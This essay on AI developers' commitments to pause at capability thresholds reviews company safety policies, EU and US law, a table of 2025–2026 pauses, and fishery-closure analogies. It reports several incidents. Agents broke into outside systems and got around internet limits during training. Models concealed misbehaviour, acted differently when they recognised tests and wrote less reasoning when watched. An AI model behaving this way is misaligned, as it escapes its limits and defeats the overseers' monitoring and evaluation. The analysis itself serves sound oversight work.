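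At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, after deciding. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. This requirement is a stronger internal check than the one at OpenAI, where the board can step in but does not have to approve the decision.

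Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and says it would strongly consider doing so in cases the policy doesn't cover. Such a pause would depend on the judgement of the company's leaders at the time, which a tripwire is supposed to replace.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI reported that the company also made the change because burdensome obligations discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

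The first argument works only if leakage is so large that a pause creates more risk elsewhere than it removes. This could happen, for instance, if competitors' models are much more dangerous or if the paused company's safety research would have protected everyone. Anthropic has published no estimate of how likely either is.

Other companies can use the same argument. Suppose three developers would each prefer that all three pause, but none will promise to pause because the other two might continue. Two months before version 3.0, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had warned that standards could weaken collectively over time when companies measure their risk against competitors' risk.

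Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody, and that admitting this is more honest. Anthropic now has to publish a report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has also committed to disclosing when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. These commitments give outsiders more information than a statement that no model has crossed a threshold, but they don't oblige the company to act on what it reports.

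### Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page summarises the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company promises to detect when a model reaches a critical capability level and to have plans ready for reducing the risk, and says it will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". Version 3.1 of the framework, dated April, added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new text, calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement and allows outsiders little scope to hold the company to account.

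In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR found that eight of twelve published policies set conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not, though all twelve explained how the company would update its policy.

The count covers only whether a condition exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, examined the same twelve companies in more detail. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, quoting its policy and explaining the score.

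Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, Cohere had the lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall came from not adopting measures that at least one competitor already had.

The researchers applied the strict rule that Campos and colleagues had proposed, under which a company commits in advance to pause if its controls fall short. They found that most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing. It was also often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

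These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy, so it applies to a version that still contained the pledge to pause.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to keep

A company could sincerely promise to stop if a model crosses a threshold and still have a strong incentive to break its word later, because the cost is distant and uncertain when it makes the promise. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance it will ever have to stop, and that stopping would cost $5 billion. The expected cost of the promise is $500 million, and the company immediately gains trust from regulators, customers and the people it wants to hire. Once a model crosses the threshold, the cost is the full $5 billion, and the company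 has already had most of the benefit.

A company seldom has to break its commitment openly, because it also interprets the threshold. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross while the company's own models were getting close to it.

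Supporters of a "retroactive if-then commitment" extend a similar suspicion to the whole industry. They ask what conditions a cautious person would have written in 2020. One might have been to pause if an AI model appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done such things. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to conceal its misbehaviour. No industry-wide pause followed, though OpenAI has stopped some of its own work after serious incidents. Supporters conclude that developers should act as if they had signed those commitments and pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers have fully installed them. They would include borderline cases, because a pause is meant for systems that might be dangerous.

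The difficulty with the retroactive argument is that nobody signed these commitments, and people choosing conditions today know which ones models have met. Some early conditions were also mistaken. In 2023 Anthropic intended to require stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and that reaching the threshold would lead to further testing instead. The company may have learned something, or it may have found its own rule inconvenient. The retroactive argument is useful mainly because it shows how often outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a change.

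Publishing the reasons for policy changes helps a little. Anthropic lists every change to its policy with an explanation, so critics can at least see what it has weakened. It also gives its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. The SaferAI researchers found that some other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

A company can also reduce the temptation to deny a crossing by treating a model as over the threshold whenever the company cannot rule that out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has done this with models even without direct evidence that they had crossed. This is easier when the consequence is an extra safeguard than when it is a halt to development.

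Outside evaluators can check a company's interpretation, but so far they have little power to delay a decision. Anthropic must commission an external review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information outsiders need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so they could respond five weeks after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic wants the review to finish before the board considers the report and may require this later, but the reviewers could still only advise.

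A rule that covered every developer would also make the promise easier to keep, because a company that stopped would no longer lose customers to one that continued. OpenAI proposed something like this in November 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Before crossing each new capability threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with proof that they can monitor their models well enough. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as critics of company policies have long wanted, but someone other than the developer would still need to judge the proof.

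### What the law can compel

The European Union has the most direct legal power to stop a company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, large enough to matter even against the cost of a pause.

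The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but the EU AI Act gives it no explicit power to halt a training run, and a company could still use the model internally or sell it elsewhere. Officials also have to decide whether to order a withdrawal, so crossing a threshold does not trigger one automatically.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. If a pause would cost a company $5 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.02 per cent of that cost. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and neither law orders a developer to stop.

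Laws of this kind can make voluntary promises enforceable, so a company that publishes a commitment to pause and then continues may have broken the law. They also give companies a reason to promise less, because a company can't violate a commitment it never made.

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its Preparedness Framework, as the framework that California law requires. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development. The document's explicit prohibition is on deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. California could therefore probably fine OpenAI for releasing a model in breach of that prohibition, but would find it much harder to penalise the company for continuing to train one.

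## What happened when AI developers reached their thresholds

AI developers have treated a model as reaching a new capability threshold at least four times. Three times, in 2025 and early 2026, they added safeguards and released the model without a publicly visible pause. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold. The other pauses and delays of 2026 followed incidents or a decision by a company's leaders, and apparently no threshold required them.

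### Thresholds that led to safeguards

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy had already set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It made the weights harder to steal and added filters to block help with such weapons, while development and sales continued. Anthropic had loosened its rule on insiders earlier that month, before it first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard.

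OpenAI gave more notice. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it published the safeguards it was preparing, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software, and treated it as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

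OpenAI prepared for the High cyber threshold in a similar way. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines the level as a model that can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The company planned as though every new model might reach that level. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cyber, again as a precaution.

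Releasing these models didn't break any commitment, because both companies had prepared safeguards before they needed them. But each company decided for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient. The public record would look much the same if a company had called its safeguards sufficient because it had a product ready to sell.

OpenAI's later tests give some reason for doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released with a High rating, refused 59 per cent of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks. OpenAI's testers were trying to get past the refusals, and filters outside the model may catch many of the requests it didn't refuse. Still, OpenAI relies heavily on those filters if the model fails to refuse about two in five such requests.

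### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI reached its highest cyber threshold weeks after the most severe incident it has disclosed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into computer systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, was not involved.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It wrote in August that it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so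 that engineers could work on security.

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day. OpenAI had published its definition of this capability threshold in advance, but the definition contains no test score, so people had to judge whether the evidence met it. They did so within days, whereas the earlier example of a margin allowed 30 days for a decision.

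OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. Work that met the requirements continued. The company also extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

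#### Which pauses the threshold caused

The two-week halt to reinforcement learning was mainly a response to the Hugging Face incident. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it attributed the halt to the incident alone. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the halt to July, before OpenAI knew that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI would therefore probably have halted this training even if Astra had been far below the threshold.

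Because of the threshold, OpenAI paused the Astra work that failed the new security requirements, added monitoring, and later limited release. If it had applied its framework, OpenAI would have taken these measures even without the incident, though it might have set a lower security standard.

The threshold and the incident probably both contributed to OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run. The threshold mattered because the run was for a future version of Astra, but OpenAI held the run back to improve the safety and security of training environments, which the incident had shown to be weak. The hold ended on 28 August, three weeks after the Astra announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI interrupted training or began it late, because in August it called the run "planned" and still on hold, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run.

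Smaller training runs continued under the new controls. OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September, so the restart was gradual.

#### The Critical rating and the release

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of developing attacks from known software flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test. In expert-led assessments, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

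By then, OpenAI had restarted its largest run, and it announced the rating and its confidence in the safeguards on the same day. It had paused work earlier on a suspicion, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But it also chose the scope of the pause and let some Astra work continue, and the framework's requirement to halt development never visibly stopped all work on the model.

The record fits two explanations for the 25 days between the first warning and the rating. Further tests may have taken that long. OpenAI also had a reason to finish the safeguards before confirming the rating, since confirming it earlier would have made it harder to continue any development.

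OpenAI based its confidence partly on Astra's better behaviour in tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreak requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests informed by the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards removed, Astra never tried to get into systems outside its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56 per cent of the time.

That result is less reassuring if the model recognised the tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), researchers found that around half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. By this account, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

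OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down, which doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. This precaution makes the written reasoning more useful as evidence, but evaluators still need other ways to check a model that writes less when someone is watching.

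The release began on 3 September with a limited set of customers. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated that the continuing monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. These restrictions could affect risk for longer than the pauses did, because they apply while people are using the model.

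### OpenAI's other pauses

Some of OpenAI's pauses were unrelated to a capability threshold. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks and made available to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design better tests. The company discovered the problem only through internal use, and a rule based on the earlier test results would not have triggered a pause.

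OpenAI's second large training pause came in September. On the 25th, the company disclosed that agents searching federal government websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions, and hours later it paused training of its latest models. The Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes the pause to a more recent incident, citing an OpenAI report that an agent had got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI had stopped that training run before it announced the wider pause.

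The pause also covered evaluation and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, but gave no measurable standard for this. It expected to pause again as AI develops. It is unclear how long this pause lasted. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman published an essay that cited the pause as a safety decision with "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

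OpenAI also withheld a finished model. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving on the same behaviour, so a good result for one version may not carry over to the next.

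The GPT-6.1 decision comes closest to a tripwire among these cases because a test result apparently stopped a release. It would count as one if OpenAI had decided in advance what result would block the release. No such threshold is public, and OpenAI's leaders may have decided how much the result mattered only after seeing it.

Capability thresholds are poorly suited to these failures, in which models did things nobody had asked for during training or internal use. Altman acknowledged part of the problem in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that the industry's earlier frameworks focused on deploying finished models, and that developers now needed tools for safe training and evaluation. OpenAI has started writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects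 to make a model significantly more capable.

Developers could also set thresholds for model behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. A company could decide in advance to stop work after a set number of such actions, or after a single action of a set severity. OpenAI has a similar rule for pausing an individual activity after an unresolved security alert, but its larger pauses still depended on its leaders' judgement.

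### Anthropic's pauses

In April 2026, before the summer incidents, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because it judged the model too dangerous. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, chief executive Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months. The delay appears to be the longest in the record. Despite this, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to the same blog.

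Anthropic paused again after four of its models gained access to outside computer systems during safety tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the company suspended some cyber tests of unreleased models and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that the pause in these environments lasted several weeks.

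Suspending cyber tests, unlike stopping a product launch, leaves a developer without the tests it needs to find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. If other training continues during the suspension, the model can become more dangerous without the developer noticing. A safer pause would also stop training that could raise the model's cyber capability until testing can resume. OpenAI avoided some of this problem in August by moving its safety and alignment work to secure systems first.

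### The delayed training run

In its most publicised delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay.

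*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. The extra weeks would go mainly to protecting the weights and improving the model's alignment. No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

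Anthropic therefore has a condition for reopening the decision but no public indicator or threshold. The delay shows that a company can do more than it has promised, since Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to proceed and no rule required it to wait. Amodei wants the law to block training or deployment when models reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but in his account he does not tie this delay to such a threshold.

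In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, which distinguishes his delay from the industry-wide pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

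#### Whether anyone can verify it

Tech Trenches argues that people outside Anthropic can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original start date and won't see when pretraining begins. The announced months also allow a wide range of delays. A move from November 1 to January 31 would be a delay of 13 weeks, more than twice the minimum Amodei gave.

Anthropic's stock market filing offers some support for his account. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing gave less detail about timing than the essay did, and it gave security as the main reason for the delay, while the essay also emphasised alignment.

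A bigger doubt is whether the delay changed how Anthropic used its computers. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent this period on later stages of training anyway. To check, an investigator would need the original schedule and records of what the chips did during the delay. Electricity records wouldn't be enough, because the chips can use just as much power for another job.

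Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, an employee would probably expose it. An employee might, but could also see a delay in one training run without knowing whether the company had always planned a gap. A third commenter pointed to a sacrifice besides the delay, noting that Amodei's essay also described moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A regulator with access to staffing records could check that claim more easily than it could check why the schedule had a gap.

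Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could in principle inspect all these records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access, but thezvi writes in his review of Amodei's essay that they haven't fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will change anything unless someone can act on a bad result.

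The commercial cost is uncertain too. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that delays could reduce revenue and help competitors. But it had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models three weeks before Amodei's essay, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day the essay was published. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, and the price is a poor measure of what Anthropic gave up.

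### How much harm the pauses prevented

AI developers sometimes stop valuable work, usually for weeks rather than months, but we can't tell from the public record how often crossing a threshold leads to a stop. A company that crosses a threshold and carries on has little reason to announce it, so companies probably respond less reliably than it appears from the public cases, though some may have paused work without telling anyone.

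A lack of incidents during a pause also does not show that the pause prevented any. If an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious incident each month, a developer that continued for another two weeks would still have about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one. Even if each two-week pause removed all the risk, it would take about 20 pauses to prevent one incident on average. The public record is far too small to detect an effect of that size.

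The changes developers make during a pause could matter much more than the pause itself, because better safeguards keep working afterwards. The most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI, which improved its training environments and monitoring in July and August and then resumed work. The new safeguards didn't end unauthorised behaviour, since the incident of 20 September came 23 days after the company's largest run restarted. They may still have made incidents rarer or less harmful, and Altman said in late September that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe the company had seen. But nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had continued without improving its safeguards.

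A developer could make its next pause more informative by reporting, for the periods before and after it, how many hours the paused activity ran, how many serious alerts the monitors raised, and how many of those alerts people confirmed. If monitoring had also improved, the developer could search old logs with the new monitor to separate a real change in behaviour from better detection. These figures would show whether the activity was safer after it resumed, but not how much harm the pause prevented elsewhere.

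### The cases of 2025 and 2026

| Case | Indicator or cause | Threshold fixed in advance? | What stopped | How long | What continued | Who could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Weapons-related capability | Yes | Nothing visible | No pause | Development and sales with safeguards | Users could test the filters but not weight security |
| OpenAI's High biology rating, July 2025 | Biological capability | Yes | Nothing visible | No pause | Development and sales with safeguards | Users could test the refusals |
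| OpenAI's High cyber rating, February 2026 | Cyber capability | Yes | Nothing visible | No pause | Development and sales with safeguards | Users could test the refusals |
| Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | Judgement that it was too dangerous for the public | Unclear | General release | February to June | Other products | The public could see the late release but not when the model was ready |
| OpenAI's long-task model, reported in July 2026 | Failures during staff use | No | Staff access | Unclear | Work on tests and alignment | OpenAI |
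| OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | No | Training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Existing products | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause of some Astra work, from 7 August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability | Yes, but with no test score | Work that failed the new security requirements | Varied; many jobs for at least 11 days | Astra work that met the requirements | Outside testers could check the capability but not the pause |
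| OpenAI's largest training run, August 2026 | The incident and Astra's capability | Partly | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs | OpenAI |
| Astra's restricted release, from 3 September 2026 | Critical cyber rating | Yes, but with no test score | General access to the most advanced cyber functions | No fixed end | Release of the rest of the model | Users could check their own access |
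| Anthropic's summer pauses, 2026 | Models reached outside systems during tests | No | Some cyber tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Other development | Anthropic, with some disclosure to investors |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Incidents involving its agents | No | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Unclear | Existing products | OpenAI |
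| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported in September 2026 | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope | Unclear | Planned October release | No fixed end | Earlier models | The public could see that no release followed but not the test results |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November 2026 | Judgement that alignment and security should improve first | No | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Existing products and other research | Anthropic, with some disclosure to investors |

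## Closed fisheries that did not recover

The record of AI pauses is too short to show how much harm they prevented. Fisheries scientists have decades of measurements from before and after closures, so they can test the premise that the stopped activity causes much of the risk. Managers closed the fisheries for Pacific sardine and southern Gulf of St Lawrence cod after both stocks fell below their thresholds. The catch dropped to almost nothing, yet both stocks are smaller today than when the fisheries closed.

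### How much a stop can remove

Let s be the controlled activity's share of the total hazard, e the fraction of that share that the stop removes, and l the fraction of the removed hazard that leaks back when others take up the activity. Then

fall in total hazard = s × e × (1 − l)

Suppose a stop removes 90 per cent of an activity's hazard, and half of that reduction is lost to leakage. If the activity carried 80 per cent of the total hazard, the total falls by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36 per cent. If it carried 20 per cent, the total falls by only 9 per cent. Better enforcement can't close that gap, because even a perfect stop with no leakage would remove only 20 per cent of the total.

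For most harms, s is a guess. In fisheries, scientists estimate separately how fast fishing kills the fish and how fast everything else does, including predators, hunger and disease. They express both as rates that can be added together, and a total rate of Z kills a share 1 − exp(−Z) of the fish in a year. A rate of 0.4, for example, kills 33 per cent. Fishing's share of the hazard is

s = fishing rate / (fishing rate + natural death rate)

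### Gulf of St Lawrence cod

Canada closed this fishery in 1993 and again in 2009, with very different results. The spawning stock (the weight of mature fish) had fallen from a peak of 370,000 tonnes in 1981 to 102,000 by 1993. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Assessment of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua)* (2019), the fishing rate for cod aged five to eight had peaked at nearly 0.4. Adult cod normally die of natural causes at a rate of about 0.2, so fishing could have caused up to two thirds of the deaths, though the true share was probably lower because natural deaths were already rising. After the closure cut the fishing rate to 0.007, the decline stopped and the stock grew slightly to 120,000 tonnes.

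Canada allowed a small fishery from 1999, closed it in 2003, reopened it in 2004 and closed it again in 2009. By then, the death rate from natural causes among cod aged nine and over was about 0.93, while the rate from fishing had averaged 0.06. Fishing therefore accounted for only about 6 per cent of the total death rate. The closure cut the fishing rate by nearly 90 per cent, and landings records show that no other fleet took over, but the total death rate fell by only about 6 per cent.

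Fisheries and Oceans Canada's latest full assessment, *Southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, NAFO Division 4T-4Vn (November-April), Atlantic Cod* (2024), puts the spawning stock at 36,000 tonnes in 2009 and 12,000 in 2023. The fishery was still closed then. Canada allows a catch of 300 tonnes a year, mainly for cod that boats catch while fishing for other species, and recorded landings in 2023 were 31 tonnes. Even with no catch, the assessment gives a 97 per cent chance that the stock will fall below 1,000 tonnes within 50 years.

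A 50-year projection that assumes today's conditions will persist is somewhat doubtful. The 2019 assessment projected a stock of 9,400 tonnes by 2023 with no fishing, which was somewhat too low. But its projections also showed that fishing now has little effect, since catching 300 tonnes every year instead of none lowered the expected 2023 stock by only 300 tonnes.

#### Seals, and the case against fishing

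Government scientists attribute most of the extra deaths to grey seals. Benoit, of Fisheries and Oceans Canada, reports that seal numbers have risen about 40-fold since 1960. Natural deaths among adult cod rose as the seals multiplied. Cod made up 55 to 77 per cent of the food in the stomachs of seals that fed near the cod's wintering grounds. Cod have also left their inshore feeding grounds for deeper water, where the risk from seals is lower, while fish that seals rarely eat have not moved. In one population model, seals account for all natural mortality above the normal level since 2000.

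The evidence on diet is the least certain part of this case, because what seals eat varies widely by place and season. The water where the cod spend the winter has also warmed, which could keep the stock down even with fewer seals.

Benoit attributes the original collapse to overfishing, and Oceana Canada (2019), a campaign group, blames managers who failed to keep up with modern fishing methods. Overfishing may also have made the stock more vulnerable to seals. Population growth per fish in the Gulf has fallen as the stock has shrunk, which biologists call an Allee effect. In the logistic model, it rises as a stock shrinks. Predators can cause an Allee effect if they keep hunting a species after it becomes scarce, and cod are easy to hunt because they still gather in dense groups.

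Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated that the stock crossed the threshold for this effect in 1993, at about 112,000 tonnes. But in 2003 scientists set the limit at only 80,000 tonnes. Acting earlier, when fishing still accounted for more of the danger to the stock, might have kept it from reaching this state.

A rule aimed at the larger cause of cod deaths would have to reduce the number of seals. Rossi, Cox and Benoît (2024), in *Absence of predator control increases cod extirpation risk*, examined that option with a model of several species. Oceana Canada is sceptical of a cull and cites research that found only a reduction of about 65 per cent in seals would make the cod less likely to die out. Fewer seals could also mean more herring, which may eat cod eggs and larvae.

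### Pacific sardine

Managers have kept the main US sardine fishery closed since 1 July 2015 because the estimated stock is below the catch formula's cutoff of 150,000 tonnes. *Update Assessment of the Pacific Sardine Resource in 2025* (Allen Akselrud, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) projected a stock of 30,158 tonnes, about a fifth of the cutoff. No assessment followed in 2026, so the Pacific Fishery Management Council reused that figure in *Pacific Sardine Specifications and Management Measures for 2026–27* (2026). The main fishery will stay closed until at least the end of June 2027.

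The closure stopped most of the fishing. US boats landed 23,113 tonnes of sardines in the last open season and 1,919 in the first closed one, a fall of 92 per cent. Mexico and Canada took almost nothing from this stock, so their catches offset little of that fall.

But boats caught only about 5 per cent of the stock in 2015, compared with a natural death rate of 0.53, so fishing accounted for about 9 per cent of the total death rate. The fishery was open for only half of that year, and doubling the fishing rate to allow for a full season raises the share to about 16 per cent. The closure therefore lowered the sardines' death rate by roughly 8 to 15 per cent.

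Since then the stock has risen and fallen sharply with almost no fishing. The 2025 assessment estimates that it grew from about 45,000 tonnes in July 2020 to 146,000 a year later, after an unusually large generation of young fish, then dropped to 65,000 by July 2022. Boats took about 1 per cent of the stock or less each year throughout. The Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Agenda Item Summary* (2026) describes a 1,700-year record of fish scales in the seabed off southern California that shows repeated booms and collapses long before industrial fishing. Sardines seem to do better in warm periods, but nobody is sure why or whether the pattern will continue.

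Fishing may still have made the recent decline worse. Between 2012 and 2013, US landings fell from 86,000 to 70,000 tonnes, while the official overfishing limit, which depends on the estimated size of the stock, fell by a third. Researchers have proposed a similar combination of fishing and changing sea temperatures to explain the sardine collapse of the 1940s.

The industry has disputed the indicator. The California Wetfish Producers Association (2018) complained that fishermen were seeing more sardines and that the survey had missed the fish close to shore. The producers had a commercial interest in a higher estimate, but they had a point about the missed fish, since about 99 per cent of the sardines that scientists found in 2024 were in the nearshore part of the survey. Even with those fish included, the estimate was far below the cutoff.

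The estimate may also change soon because of how managers count sardines. They have treated the sardines off the west coast as two stocks and applied the cutoff to the northern one. New research suggests there is only one stock, and the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Action in Development* sets out a plan to count all sardines in US waters together, with a final vote due in November 2026. Recent surveys found about as much sardine in the southern area as in the northern one, on average, so counting both would roughly double the current estimate, which would still be less than half the cutoff.

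### Bering Sea snow crab

In October 2022, Alaska closed its Bering Sea snow crab fishery for the first time. More than 10 billion crabs had disappeared since 2018, and federal scientists linked the loss to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. Warm water makes crabs burn more energy, and many probably starved.

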